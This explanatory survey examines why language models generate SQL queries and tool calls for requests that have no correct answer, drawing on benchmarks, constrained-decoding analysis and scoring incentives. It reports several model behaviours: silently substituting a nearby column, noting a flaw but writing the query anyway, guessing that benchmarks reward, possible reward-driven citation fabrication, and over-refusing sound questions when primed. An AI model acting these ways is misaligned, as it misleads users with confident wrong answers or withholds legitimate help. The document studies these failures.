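# Executable outputs for unanswerable requests: why models write them and what happens when they are run

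## How a question becomes a program and then an answer

Executable output is text that a language model writes and a machine can run, such as a database query, a call to a software tool, or a piece of code. It lets people put ordinary questions to systems that accept only formal languages. For example, a sales manager types a question about last year's orders, the model turns it into a query, and the database runs the query and returns a number. Most research on the subject deals with text-to-SQL, the task of translating ordinary questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases.

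Some requests are unanswerable, meaning that no program over the available data and operations gives a correct answer. The database may have no column for what the user wants to know, or the query language may have no operation to compute it. Models often write a program for such a request anyway. The program uses names that exist in the system, in a familiar arrangement, so it runs without an error and returns a result that the user has little reason to doubt.

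### From request to reply

The idea goes back to the 1960s. Liang (2016), in *Learning Executable Semantic Parsers for Natural Language Understanding*, names two early systems: LUNAR, which answered questions about a database of moon rocks, and SHRDLU, which answered questions and carried out commands in a toy world of blocks. Their programmers wrote the translation rules by hand, and the rules did not work far outside those two subjects. Later researchers trained systems to translate from examples, and large language models now do the translation.

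By the usual measure, models write these queries well. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) puts the best published result on BIRD, a set of test questions over 95 real databases, at 81.67% execution accuracy. Execution accuracy is the share of generated queries whose result matches that of a reference query. But *PRACTIQ* (Dong, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) points out that BIRD and the other main benchmarks consist of answerable questions. The score therefore doesn't measure what a model does when no reference query could exist.

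Besides the question, the model needs the schema, the list of tables, columns, relations or functions that a program may refer to. Each name in it is a symbol. Dave and colleagues give the example of a table called Orders, with the columns order_id, customer_id, order_date, year and amount, and a user who wants to know how many orders came in during 2023. The query is short:

`SELECT COUNT(*) FROM Orders WHERE year = 2023;`

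COUNT(*) counts rows, FROM names the table, and WHERE keeps only the rows that meet a condition. To write this, the model had to match "how many" with COUNT and the date with the column year. Formally, the task is to pick the most probable query, given the question q and the schema S:

Q̂ = argmax_Q Pr(Q | q, S)

Every candidate Q is a query, so the formula returns a query for any question. It can return a refusal only if a designer adds one to the candidates.

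With five columns, a user could check the model's choice at a glance, but company databases can be too large for that. In 2024, competing development teams at Microsoft and the startup Waii published a joint account of the difficulties of turning questions into SQL. Their paper, *NL2SQL is a solved problem... Not!* by Floratou, Psallidas and colleagues, describes a financial data warehouse at Microsoft with 632 tables and more than 4,000 columns, some with abbreviated names that only specialists understand.

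The query then goes to the executor, the database engine, interpreter or service that runs the program. In Liang's framework, the executor computes a result only from the program and its context (here, the contents of the database). This is good engineering because it lets one engine serve every user and every phrasing, but it also means the engine can't check the program against the user's request.

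Biswal, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Text2SQL is Not Enough*, write the whole chain as three functions:

- syn(R) → Q turns the request R into a query Q.
- exec(Q) → T runs the query and returns a table of data T.
- gen(R, T) → A writes the answer A in ordinary language.

The exec step does not receive the request, and the gen step does not receive the query. The final answer therefore combines the user's own words with whatever data the query fetched. If the query measured something other than what the user asked about, gen has no direct way to detect the mismatch. Not every system follows this scheme exactly. Plain text-to-SQL tools stop after exec and display the table, and a designer could also pass the query to gen. Agents, which are models that work in several steps with tools, may inspect the schema, run trial queries, examine the results and repair their errors. Even then, the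 engine receives only the programs, one at a time, and not the user's question.

Every step in the chain also applies outside databases. One of Liang's examples is the command "Cancel all my meetings after 4pm tomorrow", which becomes a call to a calendar's programming interface. Here the schema is the list of functions the calendar offers, the executor is the calendar service, and the result is a changed calendar instead of a number.

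### Counting the correct queries

Building on Floratou and colleagues, *ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues, 2026) defines f(q, D, K) as the set of valid queries that correctly answer a question q on a database D, given supplied knowledge K, such as a note on how a school converts marks to letter grades. If the set is empty, q is unanswerable. If it has exactly one member, q is an ordinary answerable question, and if it has two or more non-equivalent members, q is ambiguous.

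Counting only non-equivalent queries keeps trivial rewordings from inflating the total. Two queries are equivalent if they return the same result on every possible state of the database, so `year = 2023` and `2023 = year` count as one query. Two queries can agree on the current data without being equivalent. For example, counting the rows in Orders and counting its distinct customers give the same number until a customer places a second order.

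Ambiguity takes several forms. "List recent courses" has many correct queries because "recent" has no fixed limit. In an example from Dong and colleagues, "What is the maximum capacity of all stadiums?" could refer to either of two columns in a table, one for standing capacity and one for seating capacity. Sullutrone and colleagues class "What are my courses?" as ambiguous rather than unanswerable when the system does not know who is asking, because there is one valid query for each person the user might be. A clarifying question resolves all of these cases, but clarifying the user's meaning does not make an unanswerable request answerable. The system can then only decline, which researchers call abstention, and at best explain what is missing.

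The definition is exact except for the words "correctly answer", on which most of it depends. Floratou and colleagues had two people mark the ambiguous questions in an existing test set of 272. At least one of them marked 112 questions, and they agreed on only about 62% of the whole set. Deciding that a question has no correct query takes the same sort of judgement. Two experts who checked a sample of 130 questions from ABISS found the category right for 90.8% of them, which is respectable but leaves about one label in eleven in doubt.

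Authors also categorize questions differently. *Did You Ask a Good Question?* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2020), an early study of the problem, classifies ambiguous questions as unanswerable, so its percentages of "unanswerable" questions are not comparable to those from ABISS.

### Why a request can have no correct query

Lee, Chay and colleagues (2024), in *TrustSQL*, a benchmark that mixes answerable and unanswerable questions, wrote some of the latter for a small database about orchestras. It comes from Spider, a widely used collection of databases and questions, and has four tables with 23 columns:

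- **conductor**: Conductor_ID, Name, Age, Nationality, Year_of_Work
- **orchestra**: Orchestra_ID, Orchestra, Conductor_ID, Record_Company, Year_of_Founded, Major_Record_Format
- **performance**: Performance_ID, Orchestra_ID, Type, Date, Official_ratings_(millions), Weekly_rank, Share
- **show**: Show_ID, Performance_ID, If_first_show, Result, Attendance

One of their questions is "What is the average attendance capacity for all the shows?" Answering it would require a column for the number of people each show could have admitted. The annotators imagined such a column, attendance_capacity in the table show, and wrote the question as if it existed. The real table has Attendance, the number who came. Under the benchmark's literal reading of "capacity", f is empty, though a careless user might say "attendance capacity" and mean attendance, in which case a correct query does exist.

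A missing column is only one way for f to be empty. The main kinds are these:

| What is lacking | Example | Why no query is correct |
|---|---|---|
| A column | "Which orchestra has the most members?" (Lee and colleagues) | No table records the number of members |
| A relation between tables | "Which student borrowed the book titled 'ABC' from the library 'XYZ'?" (Dong and colleagues) | Students and books both have tables, but nothing links them |
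| An operation | "Identify the top three significant features that influence attendance." (Lee and colleagues) | The task is statistical analysis, which standard SQL does not offer |
| Outside knowledge | "What advantages does diversity bring to an orchestra?" (Lee and colleagues) | The answer lies in expertise that the database does not hold |
| Any link to the database | "But they say they don't have any human side effects, hum!" (Zhang and colleagues) | It is small talk, and the tables concern something else |

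Lee and colleagues sorted their questions by how close the missing column is to real ones. The capacity question is in the group where the imagined column resembles an existing one. A column for the number of members would fit naturally into the orchestra table but doesn't resemble any existing column. The most distant group includes "What aircraft does Charles Dutoit own?", for which the annotators borrowed a column from an unrelated database.

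A question that doesn't match the database at all is probably the easiest to spot. When Floratou and colleagues put Spider's questions to a database of crime records, GPT-4, now an old model, recognised every one as unanswerable, while GPT-3.5 recognised 60%. A partial mismatch is harder to spot. In their example, a table of singers has a column for the cause of death and a column called year, which holds the year of the singer's first album. Asked how many singers died of covid in 2021, a model is likely to filter correctly on the cause of death, but then filter on year = 2021. Both columns exist, but the query finds singers who died of covid and released their first album in 2021.

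Whether an operation is missing depends on the system as much as on the question. Standard SQL cannot pick out the positive reviews of a product, because that requires reading each review and judging its tone. Some newer database engines let a query call a language model on every row, so the same request has a correct program there. Biswal and colleagues tested systems on questions that needed either this kind of reading or general world knowledge. Plain text-to-SQL with Llama 3.1 got no more than 20% right on any type of question, while pipelines that experts wrote by hand with language-model operators got 55% right.

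The boundary of the outside-knowledge category is also unclear. A request for letter grades from a table of numerical marks is unanswerable until someone adds the conversion to K, after which f is no longer empty. Lee and colleagues left out requests such as "Find me patients born after WWII", where the database holds the birth dates and the only outside fact is when the war ended. A model that knows the year can write it into the query. Zhang and colleagues use the label "external knowledge" more broadly, applying it to a question about a cyclist's nation after they had removed the nation column from the table. In TrustSQL, that question would count as a missing-column case.

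### A missing name and a missing fact

The problems so far have mostly been in the schema, but a database can also have the right columns and lack the particular fact. Research on knowledge bases, or knowledge graphs, has the clearest terms for this difference. A knowledge base stores facts as triples of an entity, a relation and another entity, such as "C. Manning works at Stanford", and a query follows relations from one entity to the next.

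In *Do I have the Knowledge to Answer?*, Patidar, Faldu and colleagues (2022) started with answerable questions and deleted parts of the knowledge base used to answer them. Deleting a fact leaves the question's query intact. The query still runs, but it returns nothing if no other fact supplies an answer, a case they label "no answer". Deleting a relation from the schema, such as "located in", removes a symbol the query needs, so the question no longer has a valid query. They label this case "no knowledge". Queries over the remaining relations would still run, but they would express a different question.

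Patidar and colleagues count both cases as unanswerable because they require an answerable question to have a valid query and a non-empty result. On the most natural reading of the definition in ABISS, only "no knowledge" is unanswerable. In the "no answer" case, a correct query exists, so f has a member, and the result is empty because the database holds no matching data.

The two conventions collide when a user asks about a value that does not occur in the data. Dong and colleagues class as unanswerable the question "What is the ground name of New York Yankees?", put to a table of teams that does not include the Yankees. Yet they also describe unanswerable questions in general as those for which nobody can produce a valid query, and here one is easy to produce:

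`SELECT Ground FROM Teams WHERE Team_Name = 'New York Yankees';`

When a query runs and returns no rows, whether that is the correct answer depends on what the table is supposed to cover. If someone asks which shows drew more than 5,000 people and the table lists every show, an empty result correctly means "none". But if someone asks for the Yankees' ground and the table covers only local teams, the useful reply is that the database has no information on the Yankees. An empty result could leave the user thinking that the club has no ground. If the user had misspelt the name of a team that is in the table, an empty result would be wrong. The query text looks alike in all of these cases, so telling them apart requires knowing what the table covers or checking its actual values.

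Missing data affects SQL databases and knowledge bases differently. In SQL, a team's name is just a string inside the query, and any string is allowed, so a query about a team that isn't in the database still runs and returns an empty result. In a knowledge base, the entity is itself a symbol, so no valid query can refer to one that is missing. When Patidar and colleagues deleted an entity that a question mentioned by name, the query became invalid and the label changed to "no knowledge".

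### Three ways for a run to end

Suppose the `show` table in the orchestra database has the following three rows. The numbers are invented, and the columns `If_first_show` and `Result` are left out.

| Show_ID | Performance_ID | Attendance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 420 |
| 2 | 2 | 610 |
| 3 | 3 | 890 |

A model that does not abstain from the question about average attendance capacity could write any of several programs. The most literal is `SELECT AVG(attendance_capacity) FROM show;`. The column it names does not exist, so the engine stops with an error. The user gets no answer but learns that something went wrong. An agent that repairs its own errors might respond by looking for a column that does exist.

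A more inventive query would use attendance at a sold-out show as the capacity: `SELECT Attendance FROM show WHERE Result = 'full house';`. The table and columns it names all exist. If no row has that text under Result, the engine returns an empty result, which may make the user suspicious or may be read as "there were none". If the query counted such shows instead, the engine would return 0, which looks like a finding.

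Then there is the query that simply takes the nearest column:

`SELECT AVG(Attendance) FROM show;`

The engine adds 420, 610 and 890, divides by three and returns 640. The query is a substitute program, which runs but answers a different question from the one the user asked. If all three shows took place in a hall with room for 1,000 people, the right answer was 1,000, and no query over these 23 columns could have found it. The last step of the chain receives the question and 640, and may well write that the average attendance capacity is 640. That would be a silent failure, a wrong answer that reaches the user without an error message or other warning.

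Tool calls can end in the same three ways, except that the believable result may be an action already taken, such as removing a meeting from the calendar. The orchestra query changed nothing in the database and ran without fault. Both the query and its result, 640, would have been right if the user had asked about average attendance.

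## Theoretical reasons a model writes a program when none fits

A model might write the attendance query instead of declining because of the examples it learned from, the software that filters its output as it appears, or the tests developers use to compare models. All three explanations can apply to the same system.

### A parser that has never seen a refusal

The oldest argument is about semantic parsers, models that only translate sentences into a formal language. *Identifying Domain Adjacent Instances for Semantic Parsers* (Ferguson, Christensen and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an air travel booking system whose schema has commands for buying a ticket and for switching or cancelling a flight, but none for changing a seat. When a user types "Change my seat to 23A", every command the parser could produce is wrong, and the system might move the user to another flight.

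Ferguson and colleagues call such a request domain-adjacent, meaning that it is on the system's topic but outside its schema. They expect most of the requests a parser can't handle to be of this kind, since people usually know what a system is for without knowing exactly what it can do. The argument then goes like this:

1. Every training example pairs a request with a program.
2. Training raises the probability of the programs in the examples, and no example ever raises the probability of a refusal.
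3. The probabilities of all possible outputs add up to one for every request, including requests unlike any of the examples.
4. An unanswerable request therefore gets a program, probably one that would suit a similar-looking request.

In the notation used earlier, the sum of Pr(Q | q, S) over all programs Q is close to 1 whether or not q has a correct program. A parser could still spread that probability thinly when nothing fits, which would give its top program a low score, but Ferguson and colleagues found that confidence was only a weak signal. They took a collection of requests about eight subjects, such as recipes and basketball, removed one or two symbols from each schema, along with every training example that used them, and trained a parser on the rest. Then they checked how well the parser's confidence separated the requests that needed a removed symbol from those that didn't. On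 a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance, confidence scored between 0.57 and 0.74, depending on the subject.

The parser was also run on test sets in which a fifth of the requests were domain-adjacent, and only an empty output counted as correct for those. A perfect filter for these requests raised accuracy by 20 percentage points in all eight subjects, so the unfiltered parser must have handled none of the domain-adjacent requests correctly.

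Some domain-adjacent requests are much harder to spot than others. The researchers' detector, which looks for words that are unexpected given the training requests, scored 0.98 on requests about publications but only 0.55 on a database of people's jobs and education. That database's schema kept the symbols for when a job started and when a degree ended, but lost those for when a job ended and when a degree started. The attendance question is similarly hard to spot because nearly all of its words suit the schema.

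This explanation fits a parser of 2018, but general language models do see examples that favour refusal. They learn from text in which people often admit to not knowing something, and developers then train them to decline certain requests. Naru News' explainer *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say “I don't know”?* (2026) describes a finding by the AI company Anthropic that, in the model it studied, an internal circuit for "I don't know" was on by default, and a signal that a name was familiar switched it off. On that account, the model declines by default, and a theory has to explain why it sometimes answers instead. The signal could fire by mistake when the model recognised a name but didn't know the answer. A similar mistake is conceivable when a question about attendance at shows is put to a database with a `show` table and an `Attendance` column, since those names are recognisable.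 But the finding concerned the model's own knowledge, and extending it to schemas is a guess.

Refusals in the training data may not be enough anyway. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved a lower bound on the errors of a model after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error. The term err_iiv is the model's error rate at classifying outputs as valid or not, measured on an equal mix of valid outputs and random errors, where an output counts as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. |V|/|E| is the number of valid outputs divided by the number of erroneous ones, and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. A model is calibrated, roughly, if its probabilities match real frequencies. Put simply,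 a calibrated model that can't tell valid outputs from errors will generate errors. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, stresses that this holds even if the training data contain no errors and many abstentions.

It is less clear how much of this applies to database questions. The main example in both papers is a birthday that appears once or never in the training data, which a model can't recover by reasoning. A missing column is different because the schema is normally in the prompt, so the model could notice the absence by reading it. A better comparison is their letter-counting example. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, even though the word was in the prompt. A related model that reasons step by step spelled the word out and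 correctly answered 1. If missing columns are a similar problem, models that check the schema before answering should do much better.

The bound also applies only to pretraining. Later training can make a model less calibrated and more careful, and Kalai and colleagues point out that a program which answers a fixed list of questions and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates. The training argument is therefore strong for a parser trained only on answerable requests, but for a general model it shows at most that training on examples of refusal doesn't guarantee refusal. A general model that a company fine-tunes on its own pairs of questions and queries falls between these cases. The model could decline requests before fine-tuning, but the fine-tuning examples all have programs as answers, and theory doesn't settle how much of its earlier tendency to decline remains.

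### Removing the refusal during decoding

Constrained decoding can prevent a model from refusing even when it otherwise would. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and constrained decoding blocks, at each step, every token that would break a given grammar or schema. Developers use it because one missing brace can stop a program from running. According to *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026), constrained decoding is widespread in commercial model services and underlies tool calling.

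The procedure is masking followed by renormalising. If π(z) is the model's own probability for an option z, and A is the set of options that the grammar permits, the new probability is

q(z) = π(z) / α for z in A, and 0 otherwise, where α = Σ π(a) over all a in A

Reddy and colleagues call α the feasible mass. It is the total probability the model had given to permitted options before the software intervened.

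Take a model that chooses its whole output in one step, under a grammar that admits only queries:

| Output | Model's own probability | Probability under the grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.60 | 0 |
| Query A | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Query B | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Invalid text | 0.05 | 0 |

The two feasible queries, A and B, have a combined probability of 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.35. Dividing by this total gives 0.25 / 0.35 ≈ 0.71 for A and 0.10 / 0.35 ≈ 0.29 for B. The system is now certain to return a query, even though a refusal was originally the most likely output. A reader who saw only the final column could also mistake 0.71 for the model's confidence in A, when it only means that A is more likely than B.

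The feasible mass, α, still gives some evidence that the model would have refused. Reddy and colleagues measure the distortion at each step as log(1/α), which is zero when the model would have written a permitted option anyway and about 1.05 here (using natural logarithms). A system could record α and treat a low value as a warning, but the warning would be noisy because α is also low when the model would merely have opened with "Ok" and the format required a brace.

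#### Why real masking gives different numbers

A system could get exactly 0.71 and 0.29 by drawing whole outputs from the model and discarding everything except valid queries, but this would waste about two in three draws in this example. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) explains that *constrained decoding* became popular because it avoids this waste. But its token-by-token mask only checks whether the text so far could still become a valid output, and this changes the odds among the valid outputs.

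*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the grammar permits strings of five binary digits, except that a string starting with 0 must continue with zeros. That leaves 17 valid strings, 00000 and the 16 that start with 1. If the model assigns equal probability to all 32 possible strings, each valid one should appear with probability 1/17. But the grammar permits both 0 and 1 as the first digit, so each keeps its probability of one half. After a 0, the mask forces the remaining digits to be 0, so the model outputs 00000 half the time.

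The same can happen to the two queries. Suppose that A begins with `WITH` and B with `SELECT`, both of which can open a SQL query, and that the invalid text also begins with `SELECT` and only goes wrong later. At the first step, `WITH` has probability 0.25 and `SELECT` has 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15, which become 0.625 and 0.375 after renormalising. Once the model has written `SELECT`, the mask leaves only B, so B ends up with probability 0.375 instead of 0.29. The effect is larger if the refusal also starts like a query, for instance as a `SELECT` statement containing a message that the grammar blocks further on. `SELECT` then has probability 0.75 at the first step, so the model writes B three times as often as A, although its original probability for B was less than half that for A.

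An exact correction exists. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) states it as

p(v | y, valid) = p(v | y) · h(yv) / h(y)

where y is the text so far, v is the next token, and h is the probability that the model, writing freely from that point, would end with a valid output. In the example with only the invalid text behind `SELECT`, h is 1 after `WITH`, two thirds after `SELECT` and 0.35 at the start. The rule gives 0.25 × 1 / 0.35 ≈ 0.71 for A and 0.15 × (2/3) / 0.35 ≈ 0.29 for B, as it should. Computing h exactly is impractical because there are too many continuations, so Özgü and colleagues trained a small model to estimate it. None of this helps with unanswerable requests. A perfect correction would restore 0.71 and 0.29 and leave the refusal at zero, because the distribution it aims for contains only valid programs.

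#### Valid programs and wrong answers

The mask depends on the grammar and the text so far, not on the question, so it is the same for a user who asks about average attendance and one who asks about average attendance capacity. A mask that also checks names against the schema can make matters worse for the second user. It blocks `attendance_capacity`, an invented column that would have caused an error, and shifts the probability to names that exist, such as `Attendance`. The user may then get a wrong answer with no error to flag it. Reddy and colleagues show a similar result outside databases. A constrained model asked to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 in a fixed format returned 27, which was correctly formatted but only an intermediate value in the solution.

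The decoding argument explains why models write programs for unanswerable requests only under certain conditions. The grammar must have no way to decline, and developers don't have to write it that way. If the grammar also allows a reserved refusal, the feasible mass in the example rises to 0.95, and the refusal has a probability of 0.63. (This assumes the model puts its 0.60 on the reserved form and not on an ordinary English sentence, which the mask would still block.) The model must also be likely to refuse without the constraint. If the refusal had started at 0.02 instead of 0.60, removing it would have little effect. The argument doesn't apply to systems that use no constraint.

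### Scores that never reward a refusal

The last argument is about how people grade models. On a benchmark where every question is answerable, a correct query scores 1, while a wrong query and a refusal both score 0. If the model has a probability p of writing a correct query, answering scores p on average, which is better than refusing whenever p is above 0.

Kalai and colleagues prove that "I don't know" never scores higher than a guess on a test that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else. They compare models to students who guess in an exam because a blank earns no marks. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one, WildBench, gave partial credit. None covers text-to-SQL. The closest is SWE-bench, which grades changes to software by running tests. The text-to-SQL benchmark BIRD also gives no credit for refusing, and all its questions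 are answerable, so even a perfect ability to recognize unanswerable questions would not raise a model's score.

Grading alone doesn't change a model, so the argument also assumes that developers choose their data, methods and final models at least partly by these scores, and that the habit of guessing carries over to requests where no correct program exists. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues illustrate the pressure on developers with results from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost everything and gets more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy is still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

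#### When a refusal is worth more than a guess

Lee and colleagues designed their reliability score for TrustSQL to remove this incentive. Each question earns:

- +1 for correct SQL on an answerable question, or for a refusal of an unanswerable one
- 0 for a false refusal, meaning a refusal of a question the model could have answered correctly
- −c for wrong SQL on an answerable question, or for any SQL on an unanswerable one

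The score is the average over all questions. The penalty c represents how harmful a wrong query is relative to the benefit of a correct one. Lee and colleagues set c to 0, 10 and N, where N is the number of questions in the test. With c = N, one wrong query cancels out N correct ones.

Strictly, the benchmark gives 0 for declining any answerable question, whether or not the model would have got it right. That makes the best policy easy to derive. Let p be the probability that the question is answerable and the model's SQL is right, and let u be the probability that the question is unanswerable. Writing SQL earns 1 with probability p and −c otherwise, which averages p − c(1 − p). Refusing earns 1 with probability u and 0 otherwise, which averages u. The model should answer only if

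p − c(1 − p) > u

or, solving for c, only if c < (p − u)/(1 − p).

If p = 0.6 and u = 0.3, the remaining 0.1 is the chance that a correct query exists but the model gets it wrong. Answering scores 0.6 − 0.4c and refusing scores 0.3, so refusing scores higher once c exceeds 0.75. A user who considers a wrong number only as harmful as a right number is useful (c = 1) would want this model to decline, even though its query has a 60% chance of being right. At c = 10, the model should write a query only if it is at least 91% sure the query is correct.

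Kalai and colleagues propose a similar penalty, but in their scheme a refusal always earns 0. A wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold stated in the instructions, so answering has a positive expected score only if the model's confidence exceeds t. For t = 0.9 the penalty is 9. Since a refusal never earns a positive score, the chance that the question is unanswerable matters only through its effect on p. With p = 0.6, refusing is better once the penalty exceeds 1.5, twice the figure under the reliability score. Crediting correct refusals therefore makes refusing the better choice at a much lower penalty, but it also lets a system that declines everything score 50% on TrustSQL, where half of the questions are unanswerable.

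Both rules assume the model's probabilities are accurate, which may be the biggest limitation of changing the scores. Suppose the model mistakes attendance capacity for attendance and estimates p = 0.95 and u = 0.02. Given those estimates, it should answer at any penalty below 18.6. Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and found that they abstained more often as the stated reward for abstaining rose. But at the equivalent of penalties of 3 and 9, all four still had negative scores, worse than if they had declined every question.

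#### Replies to the scoring argument

Xing, a university mathematician who responded to Kalai and colleagues in an essay for *The Conversation*, accepts that benchmarks reward guessing but thinks the problem goes deeper, because users want confident answers to any question and working out whether an answer is reliable takes more computing than guessing. If that's right, better benchmarks would leave the commercial incentive to guess in place. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to reward models, which score a model's outputs during training. A reward model that gives higher scores to long and confident answers would directly teach fabrication, whatever the public benchmarks reward.

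The least certain part of this explanation is whether any such reward causes fabrication. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested a related idea on citations, using preregistered predictions. The study put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve open models at different stages of training. Fabrication rose from 4.8% in models that had only been pretrained to 56.7% in those with further training, as one would expect from the scoring argument. But Naboulsi had also predicted that the rise would be steepest where fabrication is most tempting, and it wasn't, either in the original twelve models or in a larger set of fifteen. Asking for citations in the prompt sharply increased fabrication in the models with further training, but those models might simply have been following instructions. Naboulsi's conclusion about whether reward is the cause is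 "possibly, but not proven". Settling the question would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

The point about instructions also applies to databases. A text-to-SQL prompt tells the model to write a query, so a model trained to follow instructions may write one even if no benchmark or reward encouraged it to guess.

### What each argument predicts

The three arguments lead to different expectations about what would change a model's behaviour:

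| Cause | What should happen if it matters | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Further training on answerable requests alone makes a model refuse less, and adding refused requests to the examples reverses this | A model keeps refusing equally often after training on programs alone |
| Constrained decoding | The same model refuses more when the constraint is off, or when the grammar includes a refusal | Removing the constraint makes no difference |
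| Scoring | Training with a penalty for wrong programs makes a model refuse more, most of all where it is least sure | Changing the reward in training leaves the rate of wrong programs as it was |

Telling a model in its prompt about the penalty for wrong answers is a weaker test of whether scoring causes guessing than changing the reward during training. If the model then abstains more, that shows it can adjust, but its original habit of guessing could still have had another cause.

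The explanations also differ on which unanswerable requests should get a program. If the grammar has no refusal, the model must write a program for every one of them, so small talk should get a query just as the attendance question does. If training is the cause, programs should be more common for requests that resemble the training examples. The same is true of scoring if the model is more confident about those requests.

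None of the three reasons would explain the following case well. Suppose a general model has seen refusals in training, works without a constraint, and has been told that a wrong query is penalized ten times as much as a right one is rewarded. If it declines the question about Charles Dutoit's aircraft but still averages the `Attendance` column when asked about capacity, it evidently can and does refuse some questions. It probably failed to detect the difference between capacity and attendance.

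## Benchmarks of database questions that have no correct query

How often a model writes SQL for a question that has no correct query depends heavily on the prompt. If the prompt only asks for SQL, current models usually write some, even when the output format lets them leave the query blank. If the prompt explains that some questions have no answer and how to respond to them, models decline most of those questions.

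### Flawed questions and an ordinary prompt

*PremiseSQL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, October 2026) reports the most detailed results for an ordinary prompt. It tested 16 models on 1,800 flawed questions and the 1,800 sound questions from which these were made. A question counts as flawed if it does not determine a single correct query, so the term covers ambiguous questions as well as unanswerable ones. The sound questions come from Spider and BIRD, and there are 200 flawed questions for each of nine types of flaw. In one flawed question, the user asks for an actor's email address, but the database has no column for email addresses.

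For eight of the types, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 rewrote sound questions to contain exactly one flaw each. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then rejected 58% of the 15,192 rewritten questions, and human reviewers rejected 65% of the rest. For the ninth type, Lin and colleagues kept the question unchanged and removed part of the schema that its query needed.

The ordinary prompt consists of the schema, the question and the instruction "Generate SQL to answer the question." The model replies in two fields, one for the SQL and one for its reasons. The SQL field may be null, meaning empty, so the model can decline, but the prompt doesn't mention that a question might be flawed. Two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, graded each response to a flawed question on two scales:

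- The abstention score is 0 for a complete query, 1 for a partial abstention or invalid SQL, and 2 for a complete abstention. Lin and colleagues rescale it to run from 0 to 1.
- The detection score is 1 if the response recognises that the question is flawed, and 0 otherwise.

The 16 models averaged 0.177 on abstention and 0.319 on detection. They also wrote SQL for 98.8% of the sound questions, so they treated the two sets much alike. The format permitted an empty query, so the lack of a way to refuse can't explain this result.

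Partial abstentions count for half in the score of 0.177, so the share of questions that the models declined could be higher. They may have declined 17.7% completely and none partially, 35.4% partially and none completely, or some mix of the two. They therefore wrote complete SQL for between 65% and 82% of the flawed questions. The true figure is probably near 82%, because partial abstentions were rare under the study's two other prompts. Models given those prompts abstained completely in about 78.3% of responses, which accounts for nearly all of their mean score of 0.786.

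The best detector was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 0.492 for detection and 0.402 for abstention, so it missed just over half of the flaws. The worst was Meta's LLaMA 4 Maverick, which scored 0.147 for detection. Newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI detected more flaws than older ones. Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 0.281, and OpenAI's scores rose from 0.261 for GPT-5.4 to 0.417 for GPT-6.1-Sol. DeepSeek's scores fell from 0.422 for V3.2 to 0.247 for the newer V4.1 Flash. Larger models weren't reliably better either. The smallest of three Qwen3.5 models, with 35 billion parameters, detected more flaws than the largest, with 397 billion.

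Models often noticed a flaw and wrote the query anyway. The largest Qwen3.5 model had a detection score of 0.315 but an abstention score of 0.054. In one published example, a user asks how many serious allergies a patient has, but the allergy table does not record severity. GPT-5.4 pointed this out in its reasons, then counted all of the patient's allergies as the closest interpretation. It seems to have been following an instruction to write SQL. Whether the user learns of the problem depends on whether the software displays the model's reasons.

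The grading seems reliable. The two judges' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (which corrects for chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect), was 0.97 for abstention and 0.91 for detection. Two people who graded 2,160 of the responses agreed with the judges about as closely. Both judges were also among the 16 models tested, but leaving out their grades for their own responses changed the averages by less than 0.001. However, the grading prompt told the judges what flaw each question was supposed to have, so their agreement doesn't show that every question really had that flaw.

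### What a warning changes

Lin and colleagues repeated the test with two other prompts. In one, they warned the model that the question might contain errors, told it to assess the question's validity before answering, and provided a field for the verdict. In the other, they told the model that the question was logically flawed, even when it was sound.

| | Ordinary prompt | Warning | Assertion |
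|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed questions: abstention score | 0.177 | 0.635 | 0.936 |
| Flawed questions: detection score | 0.319 | 0.672 | 0.931 |
| Sound questions: share that got SQL | 0.988 | 0.903 | 0.523 |
| Sound questions: share judged valid | not asked | 0.826 | 0.321 |

The warning helped models distinguish flawed questions from sound ones. If the abstention score is read as a rate, models given the ordinary prompt declined 17.7% of flawed questions and 1.2% of sound ones, a difference of 16.5 percentage points. With the warning, they declined 63.5% and 9.7%, a difference of 53.8 points. With the assertion, the difference fell to 45.9 points because models also declined nearly half of the sound questions.

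The models could recognise many of the flaws but mostly did so only when told to look, so it is hard to blame most of the failures under the ordinary prompt on an inability to see them. It isn't clear whether the warning sentence or the extra field made the difference, because Lin and colleagues introduced them together.

Caution also led models to answer fewer sound questions correctly. Lin and colleagues could check the generated SQL against a reference result for 1,726 of these questions. The proportion that ended in a correct result fell from 71.3% under the ordinary prompt to 65.2% under the warning, and to 39.9% with the assertion. Of the queries the models wrote, 72.2% were correct under both the ordinary prompt and the warning. That share would have risen under the warning if models had mainly declined the questions they were going to get wrong.

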